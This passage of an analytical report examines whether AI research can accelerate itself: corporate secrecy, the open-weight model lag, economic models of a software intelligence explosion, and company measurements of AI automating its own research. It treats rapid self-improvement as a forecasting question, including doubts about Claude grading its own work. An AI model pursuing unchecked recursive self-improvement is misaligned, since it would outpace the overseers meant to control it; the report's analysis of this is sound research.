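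Companies have produced fewer of the most-cited papers in recent years. Secrecy seems the better explanation, because companies are unlikely to have become worse at research just as they came to build nearly all the leading models. But secrecy probably explains less of the 2025 study's result, because the data end in 2021, when companies still produced 17 of the 100 most-cited papers. The timing of hires could explain more of that result.

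Better data could separate these explanations. If companies withhold their best work, the drop in citations should be larger at secretive companies than at open ones, and should grow after a company tightens its publication rules. If the drop instead reflects when companies hire researchers, a similar drop should appear among equally successful researchers who stayed at universities.

### How much the laboratories withhold

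Companies disclose less about their models than they used to. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had private training code. In 2025, developers withheld the code for 80 of 95 models and made it open source for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of their largest models.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, but then fell to 40, according to a commentary from Fudan University.

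Even developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, usually keep part of the method secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. If better data caused much of the recent progress, these developers are withholding one of the most valuable parts of the method.

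These figures measure what companies disclose about finished models, and a company can publish a useful method without saying which model uses it. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how many important methods remain unpublished or how much they add.

### Methods that came from the open literature

Published research still supplies a large part of what developers use. Every innovation on Barnett's list has a public paper or technical report, and the appendix classifies seven of the 36 as academic. The seven include byte-pair encoding (which splits text into units), the optimizer AdamW, and FlashAttention (a faster way to compute the transformer's central operation). The other 29 came from companies, including the transformer and most methods for spreading training over thousands of chips.

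The list omits what closed laboratories invented and kept secret, because Barnett looked only at open models. It also exaggerates the two developers' own contributions, since companies tend to cite themselves. DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3. A simple count also gives the transformer the same weight as a small change in number format, so it can't measure what share of the gain came from universities.

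Thirty-six innovations are few beside the 258,000 AI publications that Stanford HAI counted for 2024 alone. The comparison understates the number of useful papers, because the list covers only pretraining and each innovation built on earlier papers. But even if there were a hundred useful papers for every innovation on the list, they would be a small part of the literature.

Companies that release their models' weights have also continued to publish. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, described a technique called Attention Residuals in a paper earlier in 2026 and then used it in Kimi K3. Any competitor can now adopt the technique. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that it matched the standard design with 20% less training compute in Moonshot's tests.

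### The gap between open and closed models

If secret methods gave the leading laboratories a large advantage, open-weight models should be far behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

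Part of the 93-day lag is time since the last release. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release.

Other estimates of the lag are mostly a little longer. Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models* gives an average of three months on its capabilities index. Mozilla fitted a trend to METR's time horizons and found a lag of 4.4 months. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found very different lags depending on whether the test questions were public.

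| Measure | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| METR time horizon | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

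The last two rows suggest that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests, or that those tests' questions are in the training data. The gap in general ability is therefore probably longer than three months. It is longer still if, as Raschka points out, laboratories reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

A gap of three to ten months is still short. In less than a year, other laboratories find, copy or manage without whatever the leading ones keep secret. Compute can't be the whole explanation, since Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* describes Moonshot as competing with OpenAI and Anthropic with far fewer resources. The article attributes Kimi K3 to work across known areas, such as data, architecture and training environments, rather than to a single breakthrough.

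#### Whether distillation explains the short gap

Developers of open models might catch up through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of closed ones. This probably helps, since Hochlehnert and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's worked solutions produced gains that held up under fair testing.

The timing of releases doesn't settle the question. Two months is very little time to collect a new model's outputs, train on them and test the result, but Moonshot could have been using older models' outputs for much longer, and a developer can add distillation late in training without restarting.

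The gap may be larger on private benchmarks because imitation works best on familiar kinds of question. But training on public test questions would produce the same pattern, even without distillation. Distillation also can't explain everything that makes these models competitive. A closed model's answers don't show how to train a huge network cheaply, which is the problem that techniques such as Attention Residuals address.

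Distillation probably shortens the gap, but there is no good estimate of how much. Developers could measure it by training two copies of the same base model, one with another company's outputs and one without, and comparing both on private tests. If most of the advantage disappeared without those outputs, the short gap would mainly be evidence that developers can copy capabilities from each other's products, and would be only weak evidence about the value of published research.

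### How to test whether the literature feeds the frontier

The open-weight gap measures how quickly others can follow the leading laboratories, not whether those laboratories need anyone else's papers. The same gap could arise if closed laboratories depended heavily on the literature or if they ignored it and open developers copied them.

The most direct test would be an audit inside a leading laboratory. Its staff would list the methods in their latest model and record whether each came from an outside paper, the company's own published work or unpublished work. They would then remove the methods in groups and measure, at several scales, how much extra compute the model needs. Barnett suggests doing part of this for open models by estimating the efficiency gain from each innovation, and interviewing researchers about their unpublished experiments.

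Outsiders could train a model using only published methods and data, with the same compute as a closed model, and compare how well the two perform. The gap would measure the value of everything the laboratory keeps secret, including its data. Matching the latest models would take more compute than outsiders could realistically get, but a university consortium could attempt the comparison with models from two or three years ago.

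Researchers could also watch whether the gap grows. Leading laboratories have published less for several years, so if their private discoveries matter and stay private, their lead should grow as those discoveries accumulate. The evidence so far conflicts. On the 17 benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?*, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has been wider since. In Raschka's figures, however, the gap shrank from 130 days at R1's release to 64 days at Kimi K3.1 Pro's.

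## What diminishing returns imply if AI does the research

AI companies have kept progress going by hiring more people and buying more compute. If AI systems take over the research, making the software more efficient will also add researchers, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI. Those copies can then improve the software again. A software intelligence explosion would occur if this loop kept accelerating progress without additional hardware.

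Ideas still get harder to find, so the loop can also slow down. In the simplest model, progress accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

### How the feedback works

Suppose AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers is proportional to A, the efficiency of the software. Replacing research input R in the idea production function with a multiple of A gives this growth rate:

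(dA/dt)/A = c·A^(λ−β)

The constant c covers everything that stays fixed, including the number of chips. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, λ is 1 and β is 1/r, so this factor is 2^(1/r − 1).

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. At r = 0.8, it takes 1.19 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives:

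| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth doubling | 12 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 29 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| All ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 12.3 years | 5 years | 3.1 years |
| Gain after the first two years | 10-fold | 16-fold | 31-fold |

A λ below 1 brings both ratios closer to 1. With λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the previous one at r = 1.2, and 1.09 times as long at r = 0.8. For a given r, duplication therefore slows an explosion but does not change whether one happens.

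Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the same balance by counting papers. In its example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only one and a half times as many (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress accelerates as long as the number of papers needed grows less than twofold each time, because the number of researchers doubles.

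Eth and Davidson assume for simplicity that every paper adds the same amount of progress. Real papers contribute different amounts, so AI systems doing research could double their output of papers without getting any closer to the next doubling of efficiency.

The model behind these results cannot hold forever, because at r = 1.2 it implies infinitely many doublings in about four and a half years. Forethought expects r to fall as software approaches the best that a fixed stock of chips allows, and to reach zero at that limit. An explosion would end once r dropped below 1, but nobody knows how much software could improve before then.

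### The case for acceleration

Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r is currently between 1 and 4. They start from estimates such as 1.4 for image recognition, then allow for gains those estimates miss. Fine-tuning and better tools could raise r by up to a factor of two, and so could entirely new abilities.

Those estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly. With hardware fixed, Eth and Davidson lower their range to between 0.5 and 2. They still consider a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely". But both the increases and the reduction are judgements, and the final range is compatible with an explosion or with none.

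Progress could be fast for a while even if r is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, the workforce is so large when AI first takes over the research that the first doubling takes only a month. At r = 0.7, the fifth doubling takes 100 days, but the five doublings together still improve software about 30-fold in under a year. At r = 3, the fifth doubling takes less than five days.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large that first workforce could be. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. AI systems used about 500,000 tokens per research task with an eight-hour limit, so the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with thousands of human researchers at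 the leading companies.

This assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more computation to run than today's systems. Forethought points out that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. The workforce would still grow as efficiency improved, but the initial jump would be much smaller.

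Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly progress could speed up after full automation. They average estimates for three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of training efficiency takes 76% as long as the last. They start from the present pace, at which better software doubles efficiency about every 4.5 months. If r stays the same and nothing else slows progress, it would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

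Ho and Whitfill, who made the estimates, consider a λ this far above 1 unrealistic. With the same r, the year and a half becomes almost two years if λ is 1 and nearly four years if λ is 0.5.

Compute is the bigger problem. Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates without the two-thirds cut that Ho and Whitfill apply when staff can grow but experimental compute cannot. With that cut, λ falls to about 0.46, and each doubling takes about 46% longer than the last. The same estimates can therefore support either a tenfold speed-up or progress that keeps slowing. Chan and colleagues say they ignore limits on compute and data for simplicity, and acknowledge that growing compute may have made the estimates of r too high.

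The two analyses are also not independent, because Eth and Davidson are among Chan's co-authors and both analyses draw on estimates from Epoch AI. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams using separate data would be.

### Whether researchers can make up for missing compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra researchers can replace experimental compute. They combine the two like this:

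R = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experimental compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research input, however many researchers there are. In Ho and Whitfill's formula, σ is exactly 1.

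The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used so much more of it per researcher that its share of spending rose. Companies do this when one input can easily replace the other, and Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, at 2.58.

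They then considered a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. Here K is the number of such experiments a company can run, or its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. Training runs grew so quickly that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that researchers could not substitute for those experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

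The two results conflict because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. The next table shows how much this conflict matters if compute and labour have equal weights and the number of researchers increases a hundredfold with no extra compute.

| Estimate | σ | Increase in research input | Ceiling with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any compute counts | 2.58 | 35-fold | none |
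| Any compute counts, prices calculated differently | 0.89 | 7-fold | about 325-fold |
| Only near-frontier experiments count | about 0 | none | no increase |

The middle row comes from one of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks. They describe its result as qualitatively similar, but it puts σ below 1 instead of above it, so the evidence that researchers can replace compute is weaker than the main estimate suggests. The row also shows that a ceiling need not matter soon, because research input could grow enormously before reaching it if σ is only slightly below 1.

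The estimate for near-frontier experiments has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

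#### Better software and cheaper experiments

If researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, better software relieves the shortage of compute. Forethought gives the example of algorithms so efficient that a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3. Every researcher with a laptop could then run experiments that once required a data centre.

If experiments have to keep up with the leading models, better software doesn't let a company run more near-frontier experiments. A given experiment takes less compute, but the leading models become more advanced in the same proportion. Under this assumption, Whitfill and Wu find that an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves (β below 0), which they consider fairly implausible.

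Researchers might avoid the problem by learning to extrapolate from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how a known design behaves at a larger size is probably easier than predicting which new design will work best at that size. Also, in Whitfill and Wu's model, the ability to extrapolate can affect whether an explosion occurs only if AI researchers keep getting better at it.

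Fixed hardware would also remove a source of past discoveries. Eth and Davidson suggest that each increase in compute may have given researchers new, easy-to-find ideas that worked only at the new scale. The transformer may be one such idea. Once the number of chips stops growing, r could be much lower.

### How many researchers can work at once

A larger workforce speeds up research only if its members can do different useful things. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will greatly accelerate technology because total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Even if that growth figure is right, it measures research input, and progress depends on how much of that input researchers can use.

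In the idea production function, λ is constant, so every doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same factor, without limit. With λ = 0.5, about 2.8 billion times as many researchers could make a year's progress in ten minutes. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible, because some steps have to wait for others. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

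Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort people or AI systems can use at once. The limit depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, which includes anything that helps researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as software that manages a team of AI agents. Effective research input is then the smaller of the available effort and the amount this technology allows.

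If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual condition for an explosion, an r above 1, still applies. If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves more slowly than both, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely, so an r above 1 would be necessary for an explosion but not sufficient.

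AI researchers can coordinate more easily than human researchers in some ways, because new copies can start with the same knowledge as existing ones and share code and results immediately. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But copies of one model tend to think alike, so they are more likely to duplicate each other's work. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred copies of Einstein.

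Historical data cannot show how a million AI researchers would perform, because no field has ever had that many researchers. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed time. The results would show the group size at which additional agents start to repeat each other's work. Researchers could then improve the coordination tools and see whether that size changes.

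### Tasks that still need people

Automation may also leave some essential tasks to people for years. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) identifies three factors that determine how much AI can speed up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Tadepalli models AI research using the same factors.

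In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that all contribute to the result, and progress on one only partly makes up for slow progress on another. AI can perform a share α of them. As α rises, people move to the tasks that are left. Even if AI labour were unlimited, research input could be at most this many times what the people could achieve alone:

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli sets σ, which measures how well progress on one task can replace progress on another, at 0.61. At that value, unlimited AI labour raises research input at most sixfold if half the tasks are automated, and about 370-fold if 90% are. Continued acceleration therefore requires the share of tasks left to people to keep shrinking.

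Automating more tasks is not enough either, because a fixed number of chips has to cover all of them. If a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for the equivalent of 1,000 more, its total research input cannot exceed the equivalent of 2,000 people, however many tasks AI can do. More efficient software raises this limit by getting more AI labour from the same chips.

A software intelligence explosion therefore has two conditions in this model. The returns for efficiency must be above 1, and so must the returns for capability, which Tadepalli calculates as:

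r_C = k·s·g_h / ((1 − σ)·g_R)

Here g_h is the growth rate of METR's time horizon, s is the share of that growth due to better software, and g_R is the growth rate of research staff. The constant k describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks. With Tadepalli's value of k, 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people.

The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so both conditions hold, though the efficiency condition only barely does. The capability estimate is probably too high. The value of k comes from 96 of METR's test tasks, which may not resemble the work inside an AI company. The model also treats a task as automated once its length is within the time horizon, even though AI completes tasks of that length only half the time. Still, the capability estimate would have to be more than three times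 the true value for the condition to fail.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from ranges meant to span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the sets, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the other 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak and too old to support such an estimate.

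A more informative result is that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth had one. Tadepalli's range for efficiency growth, about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, excludes Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold. If that guess is right, the efficiency condition is comfortably met.

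Tadepalli's model leaves out several factors, which makes its result hard to interpret. It includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute they need for experiments. If research can't do without near-frontier experiments, there might not be an explosion even in simulations where both conditions hold. On the other hand, the model never reaches full automation, and it leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing which ideas to pursue.

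### How long training runs change the growth path

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, with each small gain in software immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, many gains have to wait for a new model, which Chan and colleagues note can take three months or more to train. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines what happens when each cycle of the feedback loop takes time.

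Ord distinguishes three kinds of growth, including exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and singular growth, in which infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. For example, if successive doublings take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, the total never exceeds two years. The standard model produces singular growth when r is above 1.

The third kind of growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. If successive doublings take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, each is shorter than the last, but the total time they take grows without limit. A rising growth rate alone therefore doesn't show that progress is heading for singular growth.

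Singular growth is impossible if each trip around the loop takes some minimum time, because only a finite number of trips can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Progress can still accelerate if each new model improves on the last by a larger factor. If the factor stays the same, growth settles into a fast exponential.

If each doubling in the earlier example (r = 1.2) needed its own three-month training run, the doubling time would shrink from six months to three by the seventh doubling and then stay there. Software would keep improving 16-fold a year instead of accelerating without limit.

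Developers could shorten their training runs. In Forethought's example, a developer uses a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training runs to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Developers can also improve a model's tools and instructions without retraining it. Ord doubts that these quick improvements can continue for long if the model stays the same, and expects every kind of loop to have some minimum duration.

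Ord considers it plausible that growth in an explosion would first accelerate as AI replaced people and the loop got shorter, then continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off as software approached its limits. A minimum loop time therefore rules out the most extreme version of an explosion, but not a dangerous one. Even if automation only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would take only a year.

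### What a surge of researchers can achieve

In the idea production function, if research input rises tenfold and then stays constant, progress initially speeds up by a factor of 10^λ. The boost fades as ideas get harder to find, and progress returns to its original rate once the technology has improved by a factor of 10^r. That is about a 12-fold improvement at r = 1.07 and about a threefold improvement at r = 0.5.

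This applies to people who enter the field and write papers, and to AI systems if their number is fixed. But an AI workforce can have a lasting effect because its size grows with the efficiency of the software. The surge in papers so far is poor evidence for or against an explosion, because better AI may attract more people to the field but doesn't create new experts in proportion to its efficiency.

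Groups with enough compute to test published methods at scale may already have more proposals than they can test, and millions of AI researchers could add far more. AI researchers would help more if they could predict which proposals deserve a test, since these groups could then make better use of the same chips.

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham reviewed the possible bottlenecks in a research note for METR (2026), based on a longer paper they co-wrote. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They were least certain about how much improvements in AI systems speed up the discovery of better algorithms. Chan and colleagues say that better estimates of r require data on how companies divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which companies could publish.

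## What has been measured so far as AI takes over research work

The leading AI companies have begun to publish some of the data that Chan and colleagues ask for. Most of the figures measure activity, such as how much code AI writes or how many experiments researchers run. Others measure how many research tasks AI completes. Only a few concern the pace of AI progress itself, and those are the least certain. A company can produce far more code and finish many more tasks without its models improving any faster, just as researchers in a field can publish more papers without learning more.

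### Code, experiments and computing bills

Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which cites a securities filing. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Chan and colleagues note that AI's share of approved code rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% by May 2026.

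The volume of code rose too abruptly to be a good guide to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier report by Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that lines of code per engineer rose eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If the two figures count the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter, and it is hard to believe that research did too. AI may write longer code than people would, or do jobs that engineers used to think weren't worth the time.

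OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on AI agents. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). Before June, the agents worked fewer hours than the people did. The number of experiments per researcher was also higher in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI points out that its computing power grew significantly too.

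In mid-August the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put this at $2,400. The heaviest users had bills of up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

The November report lists lines of code and numbers of experiments as outputs, alongside an index of model capability. In the idea production function, only capability would count as progress. Code and experiments are steps towards it, and the agents' labour is a research input. Paper counts are similarly ambiguous, since they may reflect progress or only the work towards it.

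Counting the agents' labour as input could make research look less productive. Tadepalli's r of 1.07 is based on efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year and staff growing 2.4-fold. If agents made total research input grow fivefold a year and efficiency still grew 2.5-fold, r would eventually fall to about 0.57 (ln 2.5 divided by ln 5). Input may well be growing that fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

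### Tasks that AI leads or completes

By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how the company made it:

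1. Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and drew up a list of about 15,000 model development tasks.
2. It arranged these in a hierarchy of 542 headings, 378 of which are the most detailed categories.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out these tasks and how much of the work AI does.
4. Separate Claude graders rated the level of automation on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (fully autonomous).

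Work counts as AI-led at AL4, where AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. None of the work reached AL5. Over 90% was at least collaborative, meaning that people and AI shared it.

The estimate has two main weaknesses. Claude rates work that Claude did, and although the graders are separate copies, they may share its blind spots. The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how sudden the change was, because many tasks could have been just below AL4 in February and reached it at about the same time. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, which would let them check the ratings.

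Even if the 26% is accurate, the effect on research could be modest. In Tadepalli's model, unlimited AI labour on 26% of tasks raises research input at most 2.2-fold (0.74 to the power −1/0.39), because people still have to do the rest. The need to supervise AI-led work lowers this limit, and AI's help with the other tasks raises it.

OpenAI found that in October its agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

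These rates are estimates. In the September study, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. The rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. They can rise because researchers learn what agents do well, and delegating harder work can hold them down.

A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a time horizon of roughly two or three hours on OpenAI's own work. The leading models' time horizon on METR's test suite had passed 16 hours by May. Real research tasks have less clear instructions and depend more on knowledge of the project, which may explain much of the difference.

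Performance also varies by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the outcomes were independent, agents would complete both without help about 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25). OpenAI similarly says that a failure at any step of research can hold up the whole process.

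Agents still do little of the planning. OpenAI sorted the agents' work into six phases, from deciding what to pursue to communicating results, and found that high-level planning made up a tiny part of the text they produced. The phases come from a taxonomy for tracking research automation that Ho proposed in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. Measuring planning by its share of the text understates its importance, since a decision that redirects a month of experiments may take only a sentence to write.

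### An AI-written paper that passed peer review

The AI Scientist, an early system that Chris Lu, Cong Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in March 2026, carried out every step of a small research project. It proposes an idea, searches the literature to see whether the idea is new, writes and runs the experiment code, plots the results and writes the paper. It tries several versions of an experiment, abandons those that fail and develops the most promising ones. Another part of the system then reviews the finished paper.

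The team picked three of the system's papers and submitted them to a workshop at ICLR 2025 with the organisers' consent. One scored high enough to be accepted, and the team withdrew it before publication, as planned. Chan and colleagues call the system an early proof of concept.

The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for ICLR's main track that year. At that rate, it would accept about two of every three typical submissions. One of the system's three hand-picked papers was accepted, which shows that the system could sometimes reach workshop standard but not that it could do so reliably. The system used models from before 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

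Acceptance also doesn't show that the paper advanced the field. Huang found almost no relationship between ICLR reviewers' scores and later changes in the direction of research. The experiment does show that paper counts could lose their remaining connection to human effort. Writing assistants speed up one step for a human author, whereas this system also ran the experiments. Anyone with enough computing power could use a similar system to produce many papers.

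### Whether AI can tell which ideas will work

Judging ideas well could matter more than producing extra papers if laboratories already have more proposals than they can test. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured this ability in language models in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and asked the models which one had scored better on a set of benchmarks.

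"Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models" tested whether a model could tell which of two research ideas would perform better on benchmarks. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 pairs of ideas and able to look up related papers, chose correctly for 77% of 1,585 new pairs, all published after the model's original training data ended. In language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts. Without fine-tuning, even the strongest models of the time did no better than guessing.

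The experts also did no better than guessing, so the model didn't need to be very accurate to beat them. Published results are an imperfect test too, since many reported gains disappear under fair testing, and the model could have learned which results tend to get published. The team therefore also tried unpublished ideas, and accuracy fell to 63.6%. That would still help a laboratory that can test only one idea from each pair, which would pick the better one about 64 times in 100 instead of 50, or 27% more often for the same compute.

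More recently, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing a next step is a narrower skill than designing a study, which models did badly in METR's November tests.

### Whether research has sped up

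In August 2026 Anthropic judged that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Code per engineer had grown far more, to over 45 times the 2024 level in the quarter that included August. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to lag behind its counts of code, experiments and completed tasks.

Researchers disagree about how much a faster workforce speeds up progress. Anthropic staff who used Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, estimated that it made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take an effect roughly ten times as large. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, interprets this as a 40-fold speed-up in labour and considers that far too high.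 Its own guess is that a fivefold speed-up would be enough, and it estimates that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eightfold.

If progress rises as a fixed power of labour speed, the three figures imply:

| Source of estimate | Labour speed-up that doubles progress | Effect of a fourfold labour speed-up on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5-fold | 1.8-fold |
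| AI Futures Project | 8-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Anthropic, as Redwood Research reads it | 40-fold | 1.3-fold |

The middle estimate matches Ho and Whitfill's formula, which gives labour an exponent of 0.33 and compute the remaining 0.67. Eight times the labour then doubles research input, and if no effort is duplicated, it also doubles the pace of progress. The disagreement is largely about how much compute limits research.

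The fourfold figure is doubtful because it comes from staff estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported smaller gains, between 1.4-fold and twofold. A 2025 trial found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. Tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a reason to prefer measurements to impressions.

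METR has made the most direct attempt to connect AI's help with the pace of progress. It estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about how to combine it. On the evidence so far, the speed-up is probably real but much smaller than the growth in activity.

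The gap between code output and progress resembles the gap between paper counts and insight. Papers and code have both become easier to produce, but reviewers and readers still have limited attention for papers, and laboratories still have limited compute, supervision and good judgment. Companies, however, have a stronger reason than universities to notice when extra activity isn't useful, because they lose money on code that doesn't improve a model or product, while a researcher can benefit from a paper that nobody uses.

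### What companies would need to measure

Cunningham and colleagues propose a test of whether AI improves research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. In simplified notation, their condition is:

r·u·c > 1

Here r is the returns to research effort, and u is the proportional rise in research input when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last factor, c, is the number of index points AI gains for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. The team sets r at 1, because efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year, and c at 6.5. For acceleration to sustain itself, u must exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra index point has to raise research input by more than about 15%.

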